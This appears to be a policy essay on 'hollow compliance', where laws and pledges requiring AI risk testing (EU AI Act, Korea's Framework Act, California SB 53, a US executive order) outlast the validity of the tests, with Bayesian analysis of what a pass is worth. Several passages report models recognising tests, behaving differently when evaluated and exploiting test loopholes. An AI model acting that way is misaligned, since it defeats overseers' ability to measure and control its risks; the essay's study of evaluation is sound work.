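# Hollow compliance: when the duty to test AI outlasts valid tests

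## Testing duties, valid tests and hollow compliance

A testing duty is an obligation to evaluate an AI model for given risks. It may come from a law, a treaty, a code of practice or a company's public pledge. The risks are usually severe: that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or act in ways that nobody can control. Evaluation, or testing, means any procedure that produces evidence about what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Others are experiments that measure how much people achieve with the model's help.

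Hollow compliance means meeting a testing duty with tests that no longer give evidence about the risk the duty is meant to address. The developer runs the tests, the model passes, and the regulator receives the report, but nobody learns anything about whether the model is dangerous. Legislators take years to revise a statute, while developers replace their models within months, so a duty can remain in force after the tests its drafters had in mind have stopped being valid.

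The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 independent experts, finds that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary risk practices into legal requirements. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. The experts call the wider problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world.

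### From duty to decision

A testing duty protects the public only at the end of a chain of steps. The duty obliges a developer to evaluate its model. Someone then chooses and runs a test, which yields a result such as a score or a count of harmful answers. Someone uses the result to draw a conclusion about the model, for example that it could not give a novice much help with a biological weapon. Finally, someone acts on that conclusion. For example, the developer releases the model, the regulator decides not to open an inquiry, or a hospital buys access.

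Laws on AI testing usually set out the duty to test, and may also name a kind of test or require the developer to report the result. They rarely specify when a result justifies a conclusion about safety, though the duty is only as useful as that conclusion is reliable. This is partly because officials can confirm from paperwork that a test took place and that the report gives the score correctly, while judging whether the score supports the conclusion means examining the test itself. That takes technical knowledge, access to the model and often new experiments.

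Ordinary speech runs together a score and the conclusion drawn from it, so the difference is easy to overlook. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates them with an example from mathematics. A system's score of 15 out of 20 on olympiad problems is a measurement. Reading that 75% as proficiency in competition algebra is an interpretation. Saying that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human is a claim that goes much further. Each step beyond the measurement adds an assumption.

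### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it. The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, whose professional bodies tie validity to the interpretation and intended use of scores. On this view, anyone who calls a test valid must say what it is valid for. A conclusion that goes further beyond the test result needs more supporting evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that success on olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

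Not every theorist of measurement accepts this account, but it strongly suggests that a legislature imposing a testing duty cannot establish once and for all that a test is valid. The models, the risks and the decisions that rest on the result all change.

Psychometricians distinguish several forms of validity, and they translate readily to, say, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon:

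- Content validity: the questions cover the steps that matter, including the difficult practical ones.
- Criterion validity: the scores agree with some independent standard, such as what people manage in a laboratory with the model's help.
- Construct validity: the test measures the ability in question, as opposed to recall of textbook facts or mere willingness to answer.
- External validity: the result holds in other settings, for instance when the user gives the model search tools or writes in another language.
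- Consequential validity: the use of the test has acceptable effects, and does not, for example, push developers to train their models for the test.

A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, says that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

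An experiment on medical advice shows that an accurate score can still lead to an unsound conclusion. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults in late summer and autumn 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about everyday health problems, and four other doctors had listed the conditions relevant to each. Every participant read a scenario, chose a course of action on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

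When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model.

Models alone scored about 61 percentage points higher than people using them, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tries to break down that gap. The models scored 95% on complete scenarios from doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% when lay people wrote the question as a single message, and to 64% when the exchange ran over several turns. A better benchmark could in principle capture all of this 31-point drop. The remaining 30 points were lost after the model had answered, when people had to decide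 what to believe and what to write down. No benchmark can measure that loss, however good its questions, because the failure happens in the person. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each share depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and that the figures may not carry over to other settings.

More realistic tests did not predict human results well either. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions that matched their scenarios. The scores were largely unrelated to how participants fared, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% corresponded to a human result below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results for a given scenario were unrelated to the human results.

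The experiment has limits. Raman and colleagues call the human condition "deployment", which overstates its realism, since the participants were reading about an illness they did not have. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether their users would do better. Nor does the study cover catastrophic risk, where the error could run the other way, because a model that looks harmless when tested alone could prove dangerous in skilled hands. But the general pattern, in which an accurate test result misleads, does carry over. The 94.9% figure was correct, and if a law had obliged the three developers to test medical accuracy before release, all three could have complied honestly and the public would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

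### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a pass exactly. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous. Let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that a dangerous model passes, and let *s* be the probability that a safe model passes. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is

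*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

The numerator is the share of all models that are dangerous and pass. The denominator is the share of all models that pass, whether dangerous or safe. Suppose one model in five is dangerous (*p* = 0.2) and a safe model passes 95% of the time (*s* = 0.95). Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, and 760 of the safe ones pass whatever the miss rate is.

| Miss rate (*m*) | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
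|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 760 | about 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 760 | about 17% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 760 | 20% |

With a miss rate of 0.1, a pass cuts the estimated risk that the model is dangerous from 20% to under 3%. With a miss rate of 0.8, a pass barely lowers it. At 0.95, dangerous and safe models pass equally often, so a pass should leave the estimate at 20%. The pass has the same legal effect in all three rows, since the developer has tested and may file the same report.

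In the case that matters most here, where *m* equals *s*, the two cancel and the formula returns *p*, so a pass leaves the probability of danger unchanged. This is true whatever the value of *p*, which nobody knows and which people who argue about AI risk disagree about by orders of magnitude. The prior probability does matter for a test that still works. If models grow more capable and *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of danger after a pass on the good test rises from 2.6% to 9.5%, even with its miss rate still at 0.1.

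The formula also shows that a low miss rate is not enough, because the ratio of *m* to *s* multiplies the odds of danger. Kaur (2026) makes this point about red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab. If a campaign provokes harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, resisting it is no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Readers cannot detect this problem from reports that give only the attack success rate.

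The ratio can exceed one, because a dangerous model that recognises tests and behaves perfectly in them may pass more reliably than a safe model that occasionally slips. A pass should then slightly increase suspicion.

Running a weak test many times may not make up for its weakness. In the table's middle row, about thirteen passes would give as much evidence as one pass on the good test, but only if they were independent, and whatever makes a test miss a danger once tends to make it miss the danger again. In the bottom row, no number of passes helps. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, and that evaluators who count a hundred make their results look stronger than they are.

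Failing a weak test can still be informative. With a miss rate of 0.8 and the other numbers as before, a model that fails has a 50% chance of being dangerous. So a regulator may have good reason to keep using an ageing test to flag possible danger, while giving its passes very little weight.

#### Fit for purpose

How low the miss rate must be depends on the decision. A test is fit for purpose when it is valid enough, for today's models and risks, to support the decision based on it. Kaur gives a rule familiar from decision theory, which is to release the model only if the odds of danger are no higher than one divided by the loss ratio. The loss ratio is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Before any test, the odds of danger in the example are one to four, so release is justified only for someone who thinks the mistake is at most 4 times as bad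 as the delay. A pass on a test with a miss rate of 0.1 raises that limit to 38. A pass on a test with a miss rate of 0.8 raises it only to 4.75, which would change almost nobody's decision. A regulator who regards a missed danger as 100 times worse than a delay should not be satisfied even by a pass on the better test alone.

AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, consists of 520 harmful requests. Kaur's figures for a test of that size show that the meaning of a clean result depends on how often a dangerous model gives harmful answers. A model that gives one in every 100 requests, on average, has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without one. The chance is 59.4% for a model that does so once in 1,000 requests and 94.9% for once in 10,000. If these are the miss rates in the formula, *p* stays at 0.2 and a safe model never gives a harmful answer, the chance that a model with a clean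 result is dangerous is about 0.1%, 13% and 19% respectively.

Kaur uses such numbers to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. For common harms, a test that finds no failures is strong evidence, sometimes stronger than a single observed failure. It is weak evidence for rare and catastrophic harms, which testing duties tend to be about.

#### Finding the miss rate

Someone has to measure *m*, and the most direct way is a positive control. The evaluator runs the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counts how often the test detects it. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the detection rate, and without it outsiders cannot judge how much evidence a pass provides. Even a published rate may overstate how well the test works on the model under test, if that model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation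 and the reference model does not.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, examine the same problem over time. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give each level a sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect a model that has reached it. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound and can never exceed the level of the most demanding test. Once models pass that level, the estimate stays the same, and each further increase in capability widens the gap between the estimate and the truth by the same amount. The model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues concede that real sensitivities are hard to estimate. Still, it shows that a miss rate depends on both the test and the model, so a rate measured on last year's model is only a guess for this year's.

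### Hollow compliance and its neighbours

Three other failures look like hollow compliance from a distance. They differ in what the developer did and in whether the test ever worked.

| | Developer ran the required test | Report is true | Test once measured the risk | Test measures it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty | No | | | |
| Fraud | Perhaps | No | | |
| Test badly chosen from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
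| Hollow compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A breach is the easiest to deal with, at least in principle, because the records will show that a test is missing. Sociologists of organisations use "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation's policy requires and what its staff do, and a breach is a gap of this kind. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to a less familiar gap, between what staff faithfully do and what the policy was meant to achieve. Hollow compliance is a gap of this second kind, so an inspector who compares conduct with the rule will find nothing wrong.

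Fraud requires deception, such as an invented result or a special version of the model for the test, but hollow compliance can happen in good faith. A careful team can run last year's test in full, report every number correctly and believe the result. It is worse when a developer has good reason to think its test catches nothing and still presents the pass to the public as proof of safety, because it is then misleading people with true statements. Whether that is legally fraud will depend on the jurisdiction and on exactly what the developer claimed.

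A hollow test differs from a badly chosen one in that it was once valid. The medical benchmarks above were badly chosen for judging whether lay people would be better off with a model, because they never measured that. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), an analysis of public benchmarks against the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, describes the same fault on a larger scale. A company could report extensive testing for bias and made-up facts while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined, including cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction, for which the analysis found no established public tests. A sceptical reviewer could have spotted that mismatch when the company chose its tests. A test that decays is harder to catch because it was valid when it was approved, and it may lose its value without any change to its text, its scoring or the law, for example because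 every new model now scores near the maximum.

The boundaries between the categories are blurry. A test may fit one developer's models but never have fitted another's. Tests also decay by degrees, as the miss rates above suggest, and compliance becomes hollow well before *m* reaches *s*. It makes sense to draw the line where a test is no longer good enough for the decision that depends on it, so regulators with different views of the stakes could draw it in different places.

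Running an empty test is also a breach if the law requires developers to use tests that are adequate to the risk, provided someone can prove the test is empty, but it is compliant if the law requires them only to test.

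## What laws and agreements require when they require testing

A law or agreement can require testing in roughly five ways, and the choice determines what a developer must still do once a test is no longer valid. It can name the test, state the purpose that testing must serve, set a quality standard for the tests, prescribe a process for assessing risk, or let each developer write its own safety framework and have an auditor check that the developer follows it. Most laws and agreements combine these options, and the table shows only the main one for each.

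| Instrument | Force and status | What the text mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Quality of the evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Process |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force since 22 January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year | Encouragement to certify; process |
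| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The developer's own framework, plus audit |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; binds agencies, voluntary for developers | A classified benchmark that agencies must maintain |
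| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; binds states that ratify it | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary; May 2024 | The developer's own risk thresholds |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audit |

### Naming a test or a purpose

In 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. The questions concern unlawful and harmful content, not dangerous capabilities. An official can enforce the requirement by comparing the score with the 90% threshold, but a provider can still comply by reaching that threshold after the questions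 stop catching bad answers. TC260 advised providers to refresh the bank about once a month. This helps with stale questions, but not if the whole format has stopped working, for instance because models recognise that they are being tested.

Legislators elsewhere have mostly avoided writing specific tests into law. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with two American documents, the standards institute NIST's risk management framework and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration. In all three, officials explain why developers must evaluate their systems but leave the method to industry. El Filali and Bedar attribute this to how quickly methods change, which would soon make a prescribed test obsolete. That concern is reasonable, but leaving the method open passes the problem of outdated tests to the company, which now chooses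 the test and decides when to replace it.

A duty with a stated purpose should hold up better when a test stops working, because the purpose still applies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI rules in countries that host no frontier developer, includes an example from New South Wales. The state's assessment framework, which a circular makes mandatory for its agencies, requires officials to establish whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. An agency whose test for deception no longer works has not established whether the system shows deception, whatever the score.

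Even when a law or agreement states the purpose of testing, somebody still has to notice that the test no longer works. Purpose clauses also often create only what lawyers call an obligation of means, which a person meets by making a proper effort, rather than an obligation of result, which a person meets only by succeeding. A duty to test "in order to identify" a danger reads most naturally as an obligation of means, so a developer that tried sincerely with a bad test has a reasonable defence.

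### The state of the art in the European Union

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is the best-known testing duty in force. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

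The requirements that a protocol be standardised and state of the art can conflict. Experts take years to agree on a standard protocol, and by then the state of the art may have moved on. A provider could have to choose between a protocol that everyone uses and a newer one that works better but that nobody has standardised.

"State of the art" is also a relative measure. It ranks a test against the other available tests, so even a test with a miss rate of 0.8 could be the best in the world. The wording does constrain providers when a better test exists, because a provider that keeps using a saturated benchmark is no longer at the state of the art. The Commission, the EU's executive, could add that the state of the art includes published knowledge of a test's defects, so that nobody may rely on a test that the field has discredited. But if the field has discredited every test for some risk,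 the provider can still run the least bad one and claim compliance, which a rule requiring tests to be fit for purpose would not allow.

The EU Code of Practice adds some detail, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) paraphrases its commitments. Signatories commit to keeping their safety framework state of the art and reviewing it at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. They evaluate models by several methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, and the Code sets standards for how valid an evaluation must be. Before a release, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment such as under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

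Much of this still binds signatories when a test stops working. A signatory must repeat the whole assessment when the circumstances that justified accepting the risk no longer hold. Discovering that a key test had stopped working ought to count as such a change, but a signatory that did not look for the fault would have no reason to act. The Code comes closer than any other instrument in the table to requiring a response when a test is no longer valid.

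The Code has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that it does not carry a presumption of conformity, the rule in EU product law that whoever follows a recognised standard is taken to comply with the law unless the authorities show otherwise. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the EU publishes in its Official Journal, carry the presumption. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry, so the Code binds only the companies that signed it.

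The Code gives providers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard would, which makes hollow compliance easier to challenge. A standard built around a particular test would keep protecting everyone who followed it after the test stopped being valid, until somebody revised the standard or withdrew its reference. When a provider relies on the Code, the Commission is freer to argue that the evidence is no longer good enough.

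According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and restrict or recall a model. Access matters most because it lets the Commission test a model itself instead of trusting the developer's test. But the Commission says it will try technical dialogue with providers first and keep its formal powers in reserve. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

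### Article 30 in South Korea

Schwab and colleagues cover twenty jurisdictions and count only two binding provisions that place an evaluation duty on the company that built the model. These are Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, though the Korean provision is much weaker than its inclusion suggests.

The article's official English title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). As the title suggests, the minister may help organisations that seek certification voluntarily, according to Chambers' legal guide *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", in the translation used in *Korea's New AI Law*, a commentary by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act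 on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as energy, health care and hiring. Users should give priority to certified systems but may choose others.

A provider that tries and fails to obtain a certificate has therefore complied, and so has one whose certificate rests on an outdated test. Schwab and colleagues seem inconsistent on this point, since their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The wording of Article 30 supports the abstract.

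Article 32 of Korea's AI Framework Act, the "Obligation to ensure AI safety", requires operators of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks over a system's life cycle. A draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute plus further criteria chosen by the minister, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. An operator whose tests are no longer valid can still complete every step of this process.

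The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) by Sangchul Park, a law professor in Seoul who has advised the government on the Act. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing. But the ministry has deferred fines for at least a year and plans to investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Under that policy, officials would probably discover that a safety test was worthless only after the harm it should have predicted had happened.

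### American states and the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves the choice of tests to the companies. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies gain power to verify their claims.

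The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators and what would lead it to update the framework. It must follow the framework, review it at least once a year and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

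Suppose a test described in the framework stops working. The developer must still run it, because it promised to, and publish the summary. Doing so complies with the law even though the test no longer works. The developer can amend the framework to drop or replace the test, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the annual review gives it an occasion to do so. But the statute sets no minimum standard for either the old test or a new one.

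One clause of SB 53 could apply to a developer that knows its test doesn't work. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would have trouble claiming that exception if it presented a pass as reassurance when its own researchers had concluded that the test catches nothing. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation. To prove such a case, the state would need the company's internal discussions of the test, and a company that never examined its test closely would have few of them.

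Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act was at first rather different from SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. This modest requirement bears directly on validity, because an outsider who can repeat a test can also find out what it misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) reports that the final text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

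Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor who measures a developer against its own framework checks whether the company did what it promised. Such an audit should catch a skipped test, and perhaps an invented result, but it will not catch a test that is no longer valid if the company promised only to run it. If the framework also promises to keep the tests adequate, the auditor has to judge their adequacy, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

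Two other California bills from 2025 concerned the people who check AI systems. The first version of SB 813 proposed that private organisations chosen by the attorney general should certify AI models, and that certification should give developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would make a certificate more useful to a developer than a clean audit, but also more harmful if the certifier's tests stopped working, because injured people would then face a legal defence based on invalid tests. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register may keep out dishonest auditors, but those who remain could still use tests that no longer work.

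### Washington's classified benchmark

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute when El Filali and Bedar wrote in February 2026. In November, Singer and colleagues were still offering California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy. The closest thing to a federal testing duty is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which places the duty on the government.

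The order gave several agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may join a voluntary framework under which they ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

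The duty to "maintain" the benchmark is unusual and useful, since most testing duties only require someone to run a test. Secrecy helps too, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. But outsiders cannot check whether the agencies are maintaining the benchmark. The government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. If the benchmark became outdated, a dangerous model could miss the designation, and the public could not tell this apart from a correct finding that the model was safe.

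In September 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stronger requirement, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Testers would have to use attacks at least as strong as those expected in real use. Because the bill ties the quality of a test to the expected threat, rather than to what other evaluators are doing as Article 55 does, the standard would not fall just because the whole field had fallen behind. It would still depend on officials correctly predicting what attackers will do.

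### How common binding duties are

Outside the United States and China, little of the official writing on AI testing is binding law. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of nineteen countries and the EU as they stood on 30 July 2026 and found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are binding law, and four of those require an evaluation: Article 55, Korea's Article 30, a provision on the European Commission's own checks of certain systems, and one on audits of AI in Brazilian courts. The remaining 130 are guidance, strategy or bills that have not passed. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted binding evaluation duties but not enacted them.

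Of the 136 provisions, 90 include self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Many provisions name a kind of test, most often safety testing, but the great majority give no benchmark, pass mark or definition of failure. Only two, one in the EU Code and one in the British AI Security Institute's description of its own work, call for human uplift testing. This measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and it comes closest to measuring weapons risk directly.

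Some governments have built testing bodies before imposing duties. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and evaluates only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. Canada and Japan have similar arrangements. Australia's main national AI instrument was still advisory in July 2026, and 13 of the country's 25 evaluation provisions came from New South Wales. Only the EU has an evaluation body with the power to act on its findings. An institute without that power may be the first to learn that a test has stopped working, but it can only publish what it finds.

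These figures come from a working paper that counts provisions, which shows where officials have written the most, not necessarily where they require the most. Its categories are partly based on the EU's own Act, which may bias the results in the EU's favor. The study also leaves out military and national security rules, as well as the two countries where most frontier models are made. Even so, the figure of six out of 136 is evidence against the idea that AI testing is already compulsory in much of the world. In most places the risk is that voluntary guidance becomes hollow, and a government that turns its guidance into law may let developers meet a legal requirement by passing a weak test.

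### International agreements

No binding treaty has a testing requirement specific to frontier models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Schwab and colleagues call the only binding international treaty on AI, covers AI systems in general. Its Article 16 obliges states to adopt measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. Retesting after a change is sensible, but the requirement applies to changes in the system, and a test can also become outdated when the risks around an unchanged system change.

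The Convention binds states, not companies. Each state has some freedom in how it addresses the risks from private companies, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives it more. Eight of the surveyed jurisdictions negotiated or signed the Convention, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

Companies have made more specific promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider internal and external evaluations, as appropriate, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

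This last promise is the strongest in any of the texts discussed here, but it depends entirely on the tests. A company has to stop only when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold and that it cannot bring the risk back down. If its tests cannot detect the crossing, the company can release the kind of model it promised to withhold without breaking its word. The same is true of any rule that takes effect when a test detects danger, including a binding one.

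The newest pledge contains less about testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls can establish whether a company runs its tests according to its procedures, as an auditor in Illinois will also be able to do.

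### Why the duties persist

If a test has stopped working, the obvious remedy is to change the law that relies on it, but this is slow. South Korea's government put an AI law on the official agenda in December 2019, according to Park. Eleven bills lapsed with one parliament, nineteen more appeared in the next, and the National Assembly passed a combined text in December 2024. By then its sponsors knew that it had gaps, but the chairman of the legislation committee argued for passing it anyway and amending it later. After the Act passed, the ministry responsible preferred to change its effect through decrees and guidelines, which needed no vote. Park objects that this changed whom the Act protects without fixing its structure.

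Amendment can be quick. The Ministry of Science and ICT's index shows that parliament amended the Korean Act twice within a year of its enactment. The articles that appear, from their numbering, to have been added since then concern research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. It is easier to agree on funding than on how to design a safety test, particularly when experts disagree too.

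Repeal is harder still, because it looks like abandoning safety. Park borrows the phrase "bashing culture" for the Korean public's habit of blaming the government after an accident if no punitive law was in place. An official who removes a useless testing duty will be blamed for the next accident, even though the test would not have prevented it. Leaving the duty in place gives the official something to point to. Even delay attracts opposition, as when Korea's National Human Rights Commission objected after the government considered postponing enforcement. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That vote was about state powers as well as safety, but it suggests that few politicians want to be seen removing AI rules.

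Ministries have their own reasons to keep a testing duty. Park, who was involved in the process and opposed the chosen approach, argues that the Korean ministry favoured a broad law partly because it widened the ministry's authority over a new industry. If he is right, the ministry is unlikely to volunteer that one of its powers no longer achieves anything. Developers may not press for repeal either if the test is cheap and they always pass.

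Duties created by executive order can be revoked in a day. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Statutes are more durable, but governments under pressure may prefer to delay them, as the EU has done with its rules for high-risk systems.

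Flexible wording gives legislators no obvious reason to review a testing requirement. SB 53 requires a state department to examine each year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, because a number such as 10²⁶ operations will visibly go out of date. It requires no such review for tests, which it never names. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods, or to follow one's own framework, will read as well in ten years as it does today.

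## How an AI test stops measuring the risk

A test of frontier AI may stay useful for only a few months. In January 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, more than doubled the number of tasks in its main test suite that would take a human eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February 2026, METR already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

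Testing can stop measuring a risk for five main reasons. Models can reach saturation, scoring so near a test's maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Test questions can leak into training data or contain errors. Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Some risks have no established public test, so developers end up testing for something else.

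How each cause affects the miss rate depends on the kind of test. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer, and the model passes if it scores below a threshold. A behaviour test measures how often a model does something it should not, and the model passes if it rarely does so.

### Saturation

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete with a given probability. (An agent is a model with tools that can act over many steps.) METR runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from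 software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon is relevant to two of the dangers that worry regulators, automated hacking and automated AI research.

To locate the crossing, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more. Once an agent solves most of the others, the estimated crossing depends on those few tasks and on statistical assumptions. In March 2026, METR reported that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

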